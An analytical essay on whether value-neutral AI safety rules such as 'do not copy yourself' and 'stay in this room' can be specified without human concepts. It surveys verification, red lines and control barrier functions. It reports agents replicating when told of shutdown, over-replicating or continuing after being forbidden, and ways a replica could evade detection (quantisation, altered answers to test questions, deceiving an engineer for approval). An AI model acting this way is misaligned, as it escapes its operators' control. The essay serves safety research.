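# Do value-neutral safety rules for AI still depend on human concepts?

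## What a value-neutral rule is and why people hoped it would be easier

A value-neutral rule for an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a safety rule whose wording makes no judgement of good or bad. For example, a software agent that can run commands on a network of servers might be told "do not copy yourself", and a mobile robot might be told "stay in this room". Neither rule contains a word like "harm" or "fair". A bystander could report that the robot had left the room without having any opinion on whether it should have.

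Such rules appeal to people who work on AI safety because the main alternative, value learning, is hard. It requires a system to represent what people want, or ought to want, in general. People disagree about that, change their minds about it and mostly cannot write it down. If a handful of rules about rooms and copies could prevent the worst outcomes, engineers could make a system safe before anyone had settled what the best outcome is. But "room" and "copy" are still human words, so a designer may have to teach the system human concepts before it can follow the rules.

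*Value-laden*, a wiki entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for alignment research, makes the clearest case for expecting neutral rules to be easier. It calls a category value-laden when nobody could reliably work out what falls under it without a lot of complicated information about human goals. Its example is an AI system that must cure cancer without important side effects. If the cure raised a patient's thyroid-stimulating hormone by 5%, probably nobody would mind, but a 5% rise in serotonin that changed the patient's emotional state a good deal would matter. Nothing in the biochemistry shows which change is important, so even a system with an excellent model of blood chemistry would need a long message describing which changes count.

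Without the word "important", the rule requires the system to minimize all side effects and check any that remain with a human operator. The category of all side effects is far larger than that of important ones, but it takes less information to describe, much as a library of every possible book holds less information than a library with only one. Similarly, the rule "Stay in this room" forbids many harmless trips down the corridor, but it spares people from having to define a harmful trip.

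### From an English sentence to something a machine can check

Explaining how such a sentence is translated for a machine requires five terms. A *world model* is the part of a system, or a separate model, that predicts what will happen, including the results of actions, for example that the robot will be in the corridor if it drives forward for three seconds. A *latent variable* is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly, such as the robot's position, which the model infers from camera images and wheel counts. An *ontology* is the set of things and properties a model uses to describe the world. One robot's model may contain rooms and doors, while another's contains only a grid of points that are solid or empty. A *predicate* is a yes-or-no test on a state or history of the world, such as "a copy exists". *Grounding* a term means specifying which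 states in a given model the term refers to. To ground "in this room" in the grid model, somebody has to decide which arrangements of grid points count, and whether a robot halfway through the doorway counts as in the room.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) fits these pieces into a family of approaches with three parts. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. The safety specification states precisely what property the system's behaviour or effects must satisfy to be acceptable. The verifier produces a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof that others can audit, that the system meets the specification *relative to the world model*. Without a world model, a verifier can only check how outputs relate to inputs, for instance which motor commands follow which camera images. The room rule concerns where the robot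 ends up, so checking it requires a model that connects motor commands to the robot's location.

For the room rule, the guarantee might look like this. Let s₀, s₁, …, sₙ be the successive states of the world, and let R be the set of states in which the robot is in the room. The verifier has to show that, under the world model and the robot's way of choosing actions,

P(sₜ ∈ R for every t from 0 to n) ≥ 1 − δ,

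where δ is the risk of failure that people are willing to accept. For the copying rule, replace R with the set of states in which no copy exists. Most of this is ordinary engineering. The English word "room" survives only in R, and choosing R is the grounding step.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, then a policy that provably meets the specification in the model should meet it in reality over n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound falls to about 37% over a thousand steps. The bound accounts for wrong predictions but not for a bad choice of R. If R includes part of the corridor, the robot can stand in the corridor even when the proof is valid and every prediction is correct.

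Critics think the scheme moves the difficulty elsewhere. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects that someone must still show that the world model matches the real world closely enough, and would rather put the effort directly into working out what might go wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson urges extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Dalrymple and colleagues answer the worry about world models by saying that every safety strategy rests on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least lets people inspect them. This is a fair reply, but making the assumptions visible doesn't make them true, including the assumption about what "room" refers to.

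### How much the specification has to contain

The same paper ranks ways of making a specification by how much safety each would give if it worked, from level 0 (no specification) to level 7. Typing "stay in this room" into a chatbot's instructions would be level 2, where a black-box AI system interprets a rule written in natural language. Three of the higher levels matter most here.

At level 3, people write rules by hand for limited properties that a formal language can express fairly easily. Engineers routinely design controllers that are guaranteed to keep a drone or robot inside a safe region, which is very nearly the room rule with R written as coordinates. Dalrymple and colleagues also list AI hardware that is provably geofenced, meaning confined to a geographical area, among the easier tasks with near-term value.

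Level 4 keeps formal logic at the top but uses neural networks to define some terms. The paper says these networks "represent learned bindings of certain human concepts to real physical states". For the copying rule, the logical part could be just "at no time does a copy exist", while a trained network decides whether a given state contains a copy. The paper describes the networks as uninterpreted, meaning nobody has established exactly what they compute, so any mistakes they make carry over into the guarantee. A more recent, related proposal, *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), would have agents build a symbolic abstraction of their surroundings while refining their predictive model, so that formal checking and learning happen together.

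A level 7 specification would completely encode everything humans might want, in all contexts. This would be value learning completed and made formal, and a neutral rule is attractive because it requires far less. Even one evaluative word causes trouble well below level 7. Dalrymple and colleagues note that "harm" is vague, and that people dispute whether some edge cases involve harm. A measurable proxy may track harm well in normal situations but stop tracking it when a capable system optimises against the proxy.

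Another advantage of neutral rules is that a system can satisfy them completely. The paper requires this of a specification because it relieves the pressure to optimise further. A robot that is in the room has fully met the room rule, while a robot told to make people as happy as possible always has more to do.

### The bet that a few such rules could be enough

A rule can be easy to state and still protect nobody from anything important. The idea that a modest set of them might protect people from the worst has a name, the *deontic sufficiency hypothesis* ("deontic" means concerning duties and prohibitions). It comes from the paper's first author, David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad. In December 2022 davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, conjectured that there is a set of features of finite trajectories, that is, of limited stretches of the world's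 history in a world model, with these properties:

- humans can understand the features;
- each takes a value of zero or below;
- if all of them are near zero, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable;
- it is feasible, with technology within scientific reach, to get them there with high probability.

The room rule is an example of such a feature. Its value is the greatest distance the robot strays beyond the walls at any moment in the trajectory, with a minus sign in front, so it is zero if the robot never leaves and falls further below zero the further it goes. Keeping a robot in a room would not secure humanity's survival, but the conjecture is that some collection of features, perhaps much cleverer than this one, lies between the full content of human ethics and the bare demand not to kill everyone. Davidad drew most of his optimism from attempts to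 formalise the boundaries between agents, and in a comment on *Boundaries for formalizing a bare bones morality* he called that approach his "current best hope for deontic sufficiency".

The hypothesis came with a companion conjecture that people could train a world model accurate enough for the purpose and understand it fully, the way scientists understand existing science. Davidad has since marked the 2022 draft as largely outdated, but its central idea reappears in davidad (2023), *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*. There he proposes specifying the absence of a catastrophe, plus perhaps a few bounded tasks such as supplying clean water, and leaving "value" for later. He concedes that the absence of a catastrophe is still hard to specify because of the difficulty of "bridging between high-level human concepts and the causal mechanisms in the world". So by his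 own account, the proposal avoids having to specify most of human value but still depends on human concepts.

A change in the funding programme that grew out of this work has made that bridge more important. Safeguarded AI, at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), originally set out to build support for letting powerful AI act only through a verified "gatekeeper". ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models had improved so quickly that paying for specialised ones no longer made sense, and that more of the money would go to verification tools. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), Nora Ammann adds that agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. She expects that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust will increasingly depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which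 humans will have to audit carefully. If proofs become easy to produce, a mistaken R will account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

### Three questions that are easy to run together

Someone who calls a rule "value-neutral" may mean that it expresses no value, that it refers to no human concept, or that nobody needs to teach the system anything about people. A rule can meet one of these conditions and fail another.

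*Does the rule express a value?* The reasons for adopting a rule always involve values, and so does the choice of δ in the formula above. Ammann observes that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk. But once those choices are made, whether the robot is inside or outside does not depend on how anyone feels about it. Words that look descriptive but contain a value judgment are harder cases. "Do not administer poison" reads like a rule about chemistry, but *Value-laden* suggests that "poison" means something like a substance with bad results for the person who takes it, and people differ over whether vodka qualifies.

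A rule can refer to a human concept without expressing any value. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asked how to specify an agent that would make as much diamond as possible, given vast computing power. He chose diamond because it has a precise physical definition. *Ontology identification*, a wiki entry on the same problem, measures the amount of diamond by the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. This definition involves no ethics, but the problem is still open and difficult because the designer has to find whatever corresponds to a carbon atom in the agent's own model of the world. Researchers call this kind of difficulty the pointers problem. Concepts such as "room" and "copy" have no chemical formula for the designer to start from.

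*Must the system learn that concept from people?* An engineer might be able to write out the definition, or people might have to label thousands of rooms and corridors to train a network. Alternatively, a model that learned only to predict its surroundings may already contain the concept. This would fit the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that many different minds in the same environment converge on roughly the same high-level concepts. Even learning from labels falls well short of value learning, because a network trained this way learns what people call a room but not whether they want robots in it.

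| Rule | Expresses a value? | Refers to a human concept? | Must people teach the concept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the robot's position within these coordinates | No | Barely | No |
| Make diamond | No | Yes, a crisp one | Probably not |
| Stay in this room | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Do not copy yourself | No | Yes | Disputed |
| Cause no important side effects | Yes | Yes | Yes |

People have proposed several answers to the disputes in the last column. In his 2023 list, davidad favours explicit definition. AI systems would help formalise scientific models from quantum chemistry up to atmospheric dynamics, and the relations between those levels, until a specification in high-level language had a fully explainable grounding in physics. People would then audit the concept instead of teaching it by example. Level 4 specifications allow some concepts to come from training but are meant to confine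 the learned part to individual terms. Those who trust natural abstractions hope for a shorter route, and davidad gave such abstractions as a reason why the best formal representations "could be shockingly compact".

Others expect that such rules will still depend on values. *Value-laden* describes programmers who train a system on the category "person" and never think to include a cryonically suspended brain, which is frozen in the hope of revival. By many natural measures such a brain is more like a rock than a living human, so the simplest category that fits the training cases will probably exclude it. Anyone who cares about not harming people would want the system to presume that the brain is a person, so an ethical consideration that had no role in the earlier cases decides this one. *AI safety as featherless bipeds with broad flat nails* extends the worry to definitions in general,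 since a description that picks out the right things today can fail once a powerful AI system starts making new things that fit it. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether "room" and "copy" behave like "person" in such new cases, or more like "diamond".

Another objection concerns the set of rules as a whole. A commenter on davidad's list raised the catastrophe in which AI-driven persuasion leaves all of humanity effectively insane. The commenter asked how anyone could specify its absence without first specifying human values, since the rule would have to distinguish being persuaded from being misled. Davidad replied that people do the evaluative reasoning while they draft the specification, and the AI system then submits only descriptive arguments that its plan complies. He would also penalise plans for pushing the world away from the course it would take without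 powerful AI. The commenter asked how he would define that divergence, since any useful plan changes the future in countless small ways. The exchange leaves open whether neutral rules can cover every catastrophe. "Stay in this room" and "do not copy yourself" are more modest tests, because each has to work only for the one thing it names.

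## Writing the rule "do not copy yourself"

To enforce "do not copy yourself", somebody has to define the predicate "a copy exists" so that it is either true or false in every state of the world model. This seems easier than defining a room, because software consists of files and a program can compare two files bit by bit. People outside AI theory want this rule too, and several published lists of things AI systems should never do include self-replication.

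### Why copying became a red line

The people who write such lists start from the difficulty of defining safety. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told a US Senate forum that "safe" is currently too general and ill-defined a requirement (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023). He proposed that regulators should at least demand proof that a system will not do certain obviously unacceptable things, and the first item on his list included self-replication. At a conference in Hong Kong, he explained that general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily write down what it means to be safe, but people can write down some things they definitely don't want, which he calls behavioural red lines (Gu, *Behavioral red lines highlighted for AI safety*, 2025). He argues that a system that crosses these lines should come off the market,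 but he does not claim that respecting them makes a system harmless. He also expects developers to learn to build more predictable systems, because otherwise they could not produce the proofs.

In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, Russell and eight co-authors say that the behaviour a good red line forbids should be "well-defined and measurable", that a violation should be a severe and obvious wrong, and that the line should hold across contexts, places and times. Their line on copying is "AI systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves." They raise no doubt about whether this line meets their criteria, but they admit that some others on their list fall short. For example, whether advice on building weapons is effective depends on what the user already knows, and countries disagree about what defamation is.

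*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, adds a procedure. Policymakers, regulators and experts first draw one boundary around definitely acceptable behaviour and another around definitely unacceptable behaviour. They then use case studies to narrow the grey area between the two until it is negligible. Developers must then show that their systems stay within the acceptable boundary, which the article concedes they probably cannot do for many current language models. It suggests that self-replication might be easier to define than "power-seeking" because it involves identifiable actions and outcomes, whereas power-seeking is hard to tell apart from ordinary resourcefulness. The work is somewhat urgent because the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched in September 2025, asked governments to reach an international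 agreement by the end of 2026.

### Comparing files

The simplest definition of a copy is a file with the same contents. Engineers can test for this quickly with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file of any size. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical. A language model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers set by training, so a monitor could record the hash of the weights and look for a match on every disk it can reach, without being taught anything about people. Identical files are also an unusually clear example of a natural latent, since you can learn the content they share from either file alone.

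But changing a single bit gives the file a completely different hash and leaves the model working as before. Quantisation is a more practical way to evade the test. It rounds the weights so that each takes up less space, for instance 4 bits instead of 16. This changes the whole file, but the model behaves much as before and runs on cheaper hardware. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) ran 4-bit versions of two language models on mid-range graphics processors for their first replication experiments. If a full-precision system made a 4-bit version of itself and started it elsewhere, no hash check would detect the working replica.

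The hash test also flags copies that nobody should worry about. A backup on a disk in storage matches, although nothing is running. If the developer has published the weights, the same file sits on many computers that the system has never touched. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a less clear-cut case. The researchers asked AI agents to install a working model on another machine, and in a minority of the successful runs the agent downloaded the weights from a public website instead of sending the ones it had. The new file matched exactly, although the agent had not transferred any of the original.

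It is also unclear which files to hash. Besides the model's weights, an agent built on a language model has a harness, the program that lets the model run commands and returns the results to it, and a prompt that gives it a task. Air and colleagues count all three as the things to be copied. The replicas in their experiments had different start-up scripts and configuration formats, so hashes of the whole installation would not have matched. A hash of the weights alone would match any unrelated system that uses the same model, such as one that suggests recipes.

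### Comparing behaviour

Another approach is to ignore the files and look at what the candidate does. Let f(x) be the original system's distribution of answers to an input x, and g(x) the candidate's. (These have to be distributions because a language model may answer the same question differently each time.) Choose a set T of test inputs and a measure d of how far apart two distributions are, from 0 for identical to 1 for completely different. Then g counts as a copy of f if

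(1/|T|) Σ d(f(x), g(x)) ≤ ε, summing over every x in T,

where ε is the error that the rule's author will tolerate. A changed bit no longer matters, and a 4-bit version will usually pass. So will a good distilled model, which is a new model that somebody has trained to imitate the answers of an old one. The file comparison had no hope of catching that, since a distilled model may share no numbers with the original and may even be a different size.

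Capable models resemble one another, so unrelated models can count as copies. Suppose T consists of multiple-choice questions, and two unrelated models each get 95% of them right. Each is wrong on only 5%, so they must agree on at least 90% of the questions. If d records whether two answers differ and ε is 0.1, the two models count as copies under the rule, even if rival companies built them. The rule's author can replace these questions with peculiar ones on which unrelated models tend to disagree, but then a real copy may no longer count as one after a little extra training. A system trying to evade the rule could also train its replica to answer the known test questions differently.

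In practice, researchers have used a much weaker test. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, define self-replication as creating a running, separate copy with "the same functionality" on a device the system can access. To check a replica, they confirmed that the model and the agent program were both running and then sent the agent a greeting. As a measure of similarity, this is a T with one item, and almost any chatbot would pass. It was good enough for the experiment because the researchers had set up the target device themselves and could see where its model had come from. They relied on the replica's history, which the formula above leaves out.

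### Asking where the copy came from

The definition can include an instance's history, so that a copy is an instance *produced by this system*. This excludes rival models that give similar answers and instances run by strangers who downloaded the same file. A world model can be used to test whether the system produced a new instance, by predicting what happens if the system acts as planned and if it does nothing, then checking whether the instance appears only in the first case.

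Many innocent things also meet that test. If a system's published answers end up in another company's training data, the resulting model would not have existed in the same form without them. If a system writes a report recommending more computing capacity, and an engineer agrees and starts ten more instances, those instances also depend on what the system did. The test can also miss real copying. If a system starts an instance of itself on a machine where an engineer was going to start one that afternoon anyway, the instance appears in both predictions, so the test doesn't count it. Philosophers who study causation have long argued about cases like these, and a safety rule has to be written before they agree.

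The word "itself" is no easier to define. Pan and colleagues excluded systems such as OpenAI's o1, which users can reach only through the company's servers, because a replica would stop working if the company switched those servers off. For them, a copy has to include the weights. But in some of the experiments by Air and colleagues, the main agent gave the copying job to a second agent running on the same model. If "itself" means any running instance of the model, the system broke the rule when it started that helper, before it had copied any weights. Air and colleagues counted a copy only once a replica on the target machine answered requests. Many coding assistants routinely start helpers like this one, so a rule against them would forbid a good deal of ordinary software work.

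### Copying with permission

Companies constantly copy weights for backups and for load balancing, which spreads users' requests over several instances of a model and starts more when demand rises. Air and colleagues note that large model transfers are routine in the industry, which makes malicious ones harder to spot. Some operators will want an AI agent to manage this work, so the rule has to become "do not copy yourself *without authorisation*".

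An experiment shows how much depends on those two words. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) put agents in charge of a simulated online service and told them to keep response times below 50 milliseconds as demand changed. Nobody told the agents to replicate, but they could start more instances of their own service, which the researchers counted as self-replication. Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4 both did so in all ten of their trials, so both violated the bare rule equally.

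The researchers therefore also measured overuse, the share of trials in which an agent created more replicas than the job required. Qwen2.5-72B did this in all ten trials, creating 66 replicas in total, while Claude Sonnet 4 never did and created 20. This is surely the difference an operator cares about, and it depends on how many replicas the job required, which is a fact about the operator's needs rather than the copies.

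An operator can turn permission into something a program can check, such as a signed message allowing up to two more replicas on named machines until Friday. The rule then refers to a human institution but still requires no judgement of good or bad. Most permission is less precise. In one variation, Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to consume cluster resources but left them responsible for the service. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating and o4-mini went from replicating in 90% of trials to 20%, while Claude Sonnet 4 still replicated in every trial. To decide whether Claude Sonnet 4 disobeyed or made a sensible choice between conflicting orders, somebody has to work out what the operator meant.

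A system can also get a valid signature by deceiving an engineer. To exclude such approvals, the rule has to distinguish informing a person from misleading one, and davidad's critic said nobody could draw that distinction without specifying human values. If the rule allows them, it stays neutral, but a persuasive system can get around it. I would rather the rule openly accept this weakness and use other safeguards against deception, such as requiring a second signature.

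### The Beijing wording

Scientists from China and the West agreed on a broader version in Beijing in March 2024, at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) rules out any AI system that can replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly agree to this and take part in it. The ban covers exact copies and also "creating new AI systems of similar or greater abilities".

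This definition closes the main loopholes in the file comparison, because a copy with one changed bit, a 4-bit version and a good distilled model all have similar abilities even though their files differ. It also covers a case that the earlier definitions missed, in which a system designs a better successor from scratch that neither resembles it nor contains any of its weights. But the rule is then no longer about copying, since it forbids an AI system to make powerful AI on its own. "Similar abilities" also needs a set of tests and a tolerance, just as "similar behaviour" did.

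The wording does not cover an AI that installs a weaker model. In the experiments by Air and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 could not move its own weights, which stay on Anthropic's servers, so the researchers had it install an open-weight Qwen model instead. Qwen is not an exact copy of Opus and, judging by this task, where Opus did far better, it is not a system of similar or greater ability either. A weaker model may still be able to spread, though. Pan and colleagues saw models with only about 14 billion parameters, small enough for a personal computer, replicate successfully.

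A draft that draws on all of these attempts might read: *the system must not cause its weights, or weights derived from them by compression or by training on its outputs, to run outside a listed set of machines or in more than a listed number of instances, unless a named person has signed an approval.* This fairly clearly permits the operator's nightly backup and forbids an unapproved working instance on somebody else's server. It is less clear whether the rule covers a dormant file on an outside server that a stranger could start later, or a model that another company trains partly on the system's published answers. Engineers can write most of the terms into a program, but "cause" and "derived from" still need work, and a program would have to apply them to machines it cannot inspect. A trained detector might help with that, but it would make mistakes of its own.

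### What the replication studies counted

Researchers have had to answer the same questions to run experiments, and their answers differ. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University counted a replica only if it had the same functionality as the original, kept running, was separate from the original and was made without human interference. They told each system to replicate itself and then left it alone. Their 2025 follow-up extended the test to 32 systems.

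RepliBench (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, divides self-replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the model's weights out, deploying them on new computers and persisting there. According to Air and colleagues, it scores these as separate tasks and never tests replication from start to finish. The *SOCK* benchmark (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) instead grades replication by level. The lowest level is copying a file within the same folder, the next is starting a new process, and higher levels involve neighbouring containers (isolated environments on one machine), remote machines and whole networks. A second scale grades how well the result persists. Air and colleagues, most of whose tests used 2026 models, required the replica to answer requests on a machine the agent had first broken into.

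| Study | What counted as success | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, December 2024 | A live, separate system with the same functionality | Llama 3.1 70B: 5 of 10 trials; Qwen2.5 72B: 9 of 10 |
| Pan and colleagues, March 2025 | The same, with model and agent both running and answering a greeting | 11 of 32 systems succeeded |
| RepliBench, 2025, as Air and colleagues report it | Separate component tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: above 50% on 15 of 20 task families, allowing ten attempts |
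| Raizada and colleagues, 2025 | Five tasks, from duplicating a file to placing one in a neighbouring container | 26 of 40 model–task pairs |
| Air and colleagues, 2026, own weights | A replica that answers requests | Qwen3.5-122B: 19%; Qwen3.6-27B: 33% |
| Air and colleagues, 2026, Qwen's weights | The same | Claude Opus 4.6: 81%; GPT-5.4: 33% |

The figures in the last column measure different abilities, so they don't show one ability growing over time. The 81% for Opus 4.6 measures skill at installing a different model. So do several older tests by AI companies and evaluators, which, as Pan and colleagues point out, required the system under test to install a small open model such as Mistral-7B. In *SOCK*, an agent could pass the task of starting a new process by launching a harmless command. The containers in that benchmark had about one gigabyte of disk space, so GPT-5 and Claude can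 only have copied agent code there, not the model.

The 2024 results are also imprecise, because each model had only ten trials. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 24% to 76% for Llama and from about 60% to 98% for Qwen. These intervals overlap, so the experiment is stronger evidence that both systems can replicate than that Qwen is better at it.

The percentages from Air and colleagues also exclude runs in which the model refused the task. This makes sense for measuring capability, but for a rule about behaviour, a refusal is a success. Counting every run lowers GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15% (12 of 82) and Qwen3.5-122B's from 19% to 7% (9 of 124). Opus 4.6's rate falls only to about 72%, because it seldom refused.

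### Whether anyone has crossed the line

Pan and colleagues say that OpenAI and Google had reported minimal risk from self-replication. Using much the same method with a somewhat better harness, they say, they got weaker models to replicate from start to finish. They suggest that the earlier evaluations failed to bring out what the models could do.

Sceptics answer that computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and the danger comes from a system that can also obtain resources and survive attempts to remove it. The Fudan systems also had a lot of help. The project folder they had to copy already contained scripts for starting the model, and in the 2025 study the researchers supplied the credentials for the target machine. Raizada and colleagues complain that self-copying experiments often leave out persistence and real-world limits such as the cost of computing power.

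Air and colleagues removed one kind of help by making the agents break into the target, and in one demonstration a model spread to three more machines in a chain after a single instruction. But each target had one deliberate weakness and no defences, and the researchers told the agent where to find it. They think the main obstacle is probably finding suitable servers in the real world. An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thinks the most powerful models can't feasibly replicate at present because they need so much hardware.

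Much of this dispute is about wording. IDAIS wrote that no system should be *able* to copy itself without approval and assistance. Telling a system to "replicate yourself" and then giving no further help is a reasonable test of that ability, and several systems have it, at least when the target is easy to reach. Under the World Economic Forum wording, a system must not *autonomously create* copies, and Russell's spoken version adds "without permission". A system that replicates because researchers told it to has permission, so these results do not show a violation.

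The evidence that AI systems replicate themselves without being told to is weaker. Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task discovered that people intended to shut it down and replicated itself without instructions. In their 2024 shutdown test, however, code written by people detected the shutdown signal and ordered the system to replicate. Air and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although the capability it measures rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. So I think Pan and colleagues were right about the Beijing line but would have been wrong to make the same claim about Russell's.

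Two leading companies have loosened their own rules on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's safety policy first treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, then in 2024 as only a checkpoint, and by 2026 no longer listed it among the thresholds for those safeguards. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a research category that does not delay a release.

### A formal test for "this computation is running"

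Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment theory, has proposed a criterion for whether the physical world is running a program. It is part of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), her theory of how an agent could reason about a universe that contains the agent itself. Roughly, the world is running a program if the state of the world depends on what the program outputs. A calculator that has just worked out 7 × 8 shows 56 and would show 54 if that were the answer, while a rock would look the same either way. The criterion does not mention files, machines or sets of test questions.

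Formally, let y be a complete list of what every program we consider outputs, and let x be a physical history of the world. A hypothesis about the world permits some pairs (y, x) and rules out others. (In the full theory, a hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges a plan by the worst of them, hence the name "infra-Bayesian".) Kosoy's construction, the *bridge transform*, adds a set α of such lists. The set must contain the true list y, and every list in it must be compatible with the same physical history x. If all the lists in α agree about a program's output, the physical history determines that output, and the program counts as running.

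Suppose a program outputs either 0 or 1. If the world contains a screen that displays the output, and the screen shows 0, only the output 0 is compatible with that world. Then α can only be {0}, and the program is running. If the world contains only a blank wall, both outputs are compatible with it, so α can be {0, 1}, and the world does not determine the output.

For the copying rule, the program would be the AI system's own computation, and x would describe everything outside its authorised hardware. File formats, encryption and the type of chip would then make no difference. If the hypothesis implies that a rewritten version always gives the same outputs, running that version counts as running the original. This is much closer to what people mean by a copy than a matching hash is, and it needs no labelled examples.

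The criterion still requires someone to specify which program is "itself". A 4-bit version whose outputs differ slightly is strictly a different program, so someone must again choose ε. If the system emails an answer to a customer, the outside world now depends on that output, and the criterion treats the computation behind it as running there. It also cannot distinguish one unauthorised replica from a thousand, because it does not count instances. Nobody has shown how to evaluate the criterion for anything as large as a language model.

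The deepest difficulty is with prohibitions. In the world with the blank wall, α could be {0, 1}, but {0} also meets the conditions, because removing a list from α only leaves fewer things to check. The bridge transform can therefore establish that a program is running, but never that it isn't. Kosoy calls the consequence the monotonicity principle, which says that the preferences of an agent of this kind can never count it as bad that a computation is running. The rule "do not copy yourself" requires exactly that preference. A verifier that used the original construction and assumed the worst would reject every plan, including one in which the system does nothing.

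## Writing the rule "stay in this room"

It is hard to decide whether a piece of software counts as a copy, but a wheeled robot in a rectangular room seems to raise no such question. Two coordinates describe the robot's position, the walls can be located with a tape measure, and control engineers have a standard method for keeping the robot inside the walls that doesn't require it to have a concept of a room.

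### Keeping a point inside a rectangle

The method relies on a *control barrier function*, a formula that scores each state of the robot by how far it is from breaking the rule. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the theory. Let x be the robot's state (its position and velocity) and u the command that goes to its motors. The designer chooses a smooth function h that is zero or positive in every state the rule allows and negative in every state it forbids. The allowed states form the safe set. Then h is a control barrier function if, in every state, the robot has at least one command u available for which

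ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = h. Deep inside the safe set, h is large, so the robot may move toward the edge quite fast. As h shrinks, the rate at which it may fall shrinks too, and at the edge, where h is zero, it must not fall at all. The mathematician Nagumo proved in the 1940s that a system stays in such a set exactly when h never falls at the boundary. The modern condition applies throughout the set, so it limits the controller before the robot reaches the edge.

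Suppose the room is 6 by 4 metres, and treat the robot's centre as a point. Its sensors locate it to within 0.1 m, it drives at up to 1 m/s, it takes 0.1 s to react, and it brakes at 2 m/s². In the worst case it is 0.1 m nearer the wall than it seems, travels another 0.1 m before the brakes engage, and then needs v²/2a to stop, where v is its speed and a its deceleration. The margin it needs is

0.1 + (1 × 0.1) + 1²/(2 × 2) = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.45 m.

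Taking 0.45 m off each side leaves a region of 5.1 by 3.1 m, about two thirds of the floor. A robot at full speed stops before the wall if it starts to brake by the edge of this region. This calculation treats the robot as a point, and a robot with a radius of 0.2 m would have a region of only 4.7 by 2.7 m.

A fixed margin wastes space when the robot is moving slowly. Ames and colleagues describe how to build h from an emergency manoeuvre instead: for each state, work out how close the robot would come to the limit if it began the manoeuvre now. For a robot that brakes as it approaches one wall, this gives

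h = d − 0.2 − v²/4,

where d is the measured distance to the wall, v is the speed towards it, and 0.2 covers the position error and the reaction time. At 1 m/s, h reaches zero 0.45 m from the wall, as before, but at half that speed the robot can come within about 0.26 m.

If u is the robot's acceleration towards the wall, h changes at the rate −v(1 + u/2). Full braking (u = −2) makes this rate zero, so the robot always has a command that satisfies the condition. With α(h) = h and a speed of 1 m/s, the robot may keep its speed but not increase it when h is 1. It must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more when h is 0.25, and as hard as it can when h is zero. Each of the other three walls gets a function of the same form. Near a corner, the designer has to check that a single command can satisfy two of these conditions at once.

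A filter can enforce all this from outside the controller. The robot's controller proposes a command, and the filter replaces it with the nearest command that meets the condition. The controller could be a large neural network that nobody understands, because the filter checks only the commands it outputs. Ames and colleagues describe an experiment in which functions of this kind kept a small wheeled robot in its lane and at least a minimum time behind the robot ahead.

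### What the theorem proves

The main theorem is that, under mild technical conditions, a robot that starts in the safe set stays there if its controller's commands always satisfy the inequality. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes this from the weaker claim that *some* controller could keep the robot there. The weaker claim is true of a robot with excellent brakes even if its controller never uses them, so whoever certifies the robot has to check the installed controller.

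Ames and colleagues point out that noise or a flaw in the model may push a system out of the safe set, but that a controller that obeys the condition will then drive it back. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts barrier functions to controllers that have only an estimate of the state. The room example handles that uncertainty crudely, with its 0.1 m allowance.

The theorem has no term for a room. People connected it to one when they measured the walls, chose a corner as the origin and decided that the doorway belonged to the corridor. These choices defined R in the earlier formula, and because people wrote R by hand, it is at level 3 in the ranking of Dalrymple and colleagues. For a single rectangular room that never changes, this work takes a few minutes and the robot doesn't have to learn anything from people.

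### What the coordinates leave out

A robot can stand at a permitted point near the door and reach an arm 0.8 m into the corridor. Its centre hasn't moved, so h is still positive. The designer can fix this by applying the rule to every point on the robot's body, but this takes more computing and leaves the robot less usable floor.

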